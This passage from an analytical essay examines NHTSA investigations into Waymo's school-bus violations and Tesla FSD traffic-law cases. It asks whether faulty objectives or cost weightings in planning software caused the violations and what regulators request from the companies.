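This case comes closest of all these to a faulty objective, because the remedy changed which of two aims took priority. However, the recall report does not specify whether that priority was a hand-written rule, a weight in a cost function or something a network had learned. It also lists the changed prediction method as the trigger. A reviewer who had approved the priority in July because it had caused no trouble would have had to reassess it after an update to another part of the software.

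Testing could easily have missed the behaviour. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the company's cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week. At an illustrative rate of one violation per 1,000 encounters, a test with 300 encounters would show no violation about three times out of four. Someone who read the ranking could have asked directly what happens when a stopped car seems to be in the bus's way.

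### The same behaviour from another cause

Austin ISD, the city's school district, had counted 19 violations by late November, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to assure it that updates were in place. Those five do not prove that the updates failed, because some cars did not receive them until 17 November. On 24 November Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix, whether it would file a recall, and whether it would stop driving at school times, as the district had requested.

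By January the district had counted 23 incidents. One of them, on 12 January 2026, had a different explanation, which involved a remote assistant's error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

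The immediate cause of this incident was a mistaken answer from a person, although on video it would look just like the behaviour in the recall, because the car stopped and then drove on too soon. The car's question suggests that its software either could not identify the scene with enough confidence or had to get confirmation before moving, and the preliminary account does not establish which. There is no sign of a wrong objective. Reversing the priority between clearing the way and staying stopped would not have prevented the error.

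Other incidents may have had different causes. Atlanta's schools told Blad of nine violations since May 2025. Some may predate the August release, but Blad does not give their dates. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that Waymo met with the Austin district in December to review data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data would help vehicles recognise buses, but Waymo has not named poor recognition as a cause.

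NHTSA announced a second inquiry, into the remedy, on 9 November 2026. It opened the inquiry, which covers 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had happened after the update, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The timing of the incidents is weaker evidence against the update than it seems, because the period after the update lasted almost a year and the period before it about two months. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

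One argument for regulating behaviour is that a regulator can demand that a car stop for school buses without knowing why it passes them. This approach worked for the rolling stop, where one function caused the violation and Tesla could switch it off. It works less well when a violation has several causes, because removing one leaves the others, and the violation returns after the company has reported it fixed.

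### What the agency asked Waymo for

NHTSA has strong powers to find out causes. In a letter dated 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, the agency made 12 requests to Waymo. It asked for video of each incident alongside the paths the car had planned and the movements it had predicted for others, and for an explanation of the decisions that led to each violation. It also asked for every relevant design change since March 2020, the reasons for each, and the measures Waymo used to assess safety. Failing to answer fully can bring fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

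None of the requests mentions a reward, a cost function or a training objective. A complete answer might still include one, because a changed cost weight is a design change and may explain a decision. But Waymo could probably answer by describing what the car had predicted and planned, without stating how the planner scored its options. The agency could get this information by asking what quantity each relevant component was trained to raise or lower, or computes to choose a path, and when that last changed.

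In January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January. The child had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle and had minor injuries (NHTSA, 2026). According to Blad, the agency will examine the car's "intended behavior in school zones" at drop-off and pick-up times. Waymo said that its car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

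If the car's perception worked as Waymo describes, the remaining question is how fast it should have been going. A car that brakes from 17 to 6 miles an hour over a certain distance could have stopped within the same distance from

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9$$

miles an hour. The speeds are approximate, but on these figures driving one or two miles an hour slower might have avoided the contact. How much a planner slows down beside parked cars outside a school is a trade-off between progress and caution. The published documents do not show how Waymo's software makes it, or whether the choice was wrong.

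Waymo's later recalls show another way to remedy a fault: keeping cars away from the conditions that trigger it. After the software let cars drive into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy (NHTSA, 2026). Because cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways, Waymo restricted freeway driving, according to its recall filing with NHTSA. Such limits can protect people within days, but they do not change the planner's priorities, so the permanent remedy still has to address the cause.

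### Red lights and wrong lanes

On 7 October 2025 the agency opened a much larger investigation, into whether Tesla's FSD breaks traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) puts the number of vehicles at 2,882,566. The allegations included running red lights and driving against traffic. TribLive gives the initial count as 58 reports, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

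NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) set out to assess whether Tesla's FSD can "accurately detect and appropriately respond to" signals, signs and lane markings. That wording covers both a car that never recognised a red light and one that recognised it but drove through it. Better image recognition would fix only the first problem. Tesla's logs might show whether the software had classified the light as red. If it had, an investigator would still have to find out whether the car matched the light to the wrong lane or gave stopping too little weight.

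*Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that complaints had risen to 62 by December. In January NHTSA (2026) moved the deadline for part of Tesla's answer from 19 January to 23 February. Tesla maintains that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to take over at any moment. Regulators say many drivers reported no warning before the car behaved erratically. A driver's duty to intervene may decide who is liable for a crash, but it doesn't explain why the car went through the light. None of these documents gives a cause or a remedy, so they support no conclusion about FSD's objective.

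Two other federal files on Tesla concern different problems and should not be used to fill that gap:

| Subject | Latest step | Vehicles | What the published file points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic violations with FSD | Partial extension to 23 February 2026 | 2,882,566 | Detection or response, not yet separated |
| FSD crashes in poor visibility | Upgraded on 18 March 2026 | 3,203,754 | Perception |
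| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | Petition under review from 9 October 2026 | About 1,000 | Nothing yet |

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a failure to detect that the cameras' view had degraded and to warn the driver. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the upgrade from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis means the agency has found signs of a real and significant problem. NHTSA's investigation *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) so far rests on a petition with three video links. A video from outside the car would not show whether it sped past a school because it missed the sign, because its map lacked the school's hours or because its software tolerates some speeding.

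Even when Tesla has answered, the public may not learn the cause. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents then on the agency's page for the visibility investigation were either fully redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised the same difficulty in November 2026. In the federal records, one of Tesla's two driver-assistance systems was reported as engaged in each crash, but this does not establish that it caused any of them. Companies have legitimate trade secrets, and NHTSA can read the material it withholds from others. But an independent engineer who wants to know whether a planner gave too little weight to a red light has to rely on NHTSA to have asked that question.
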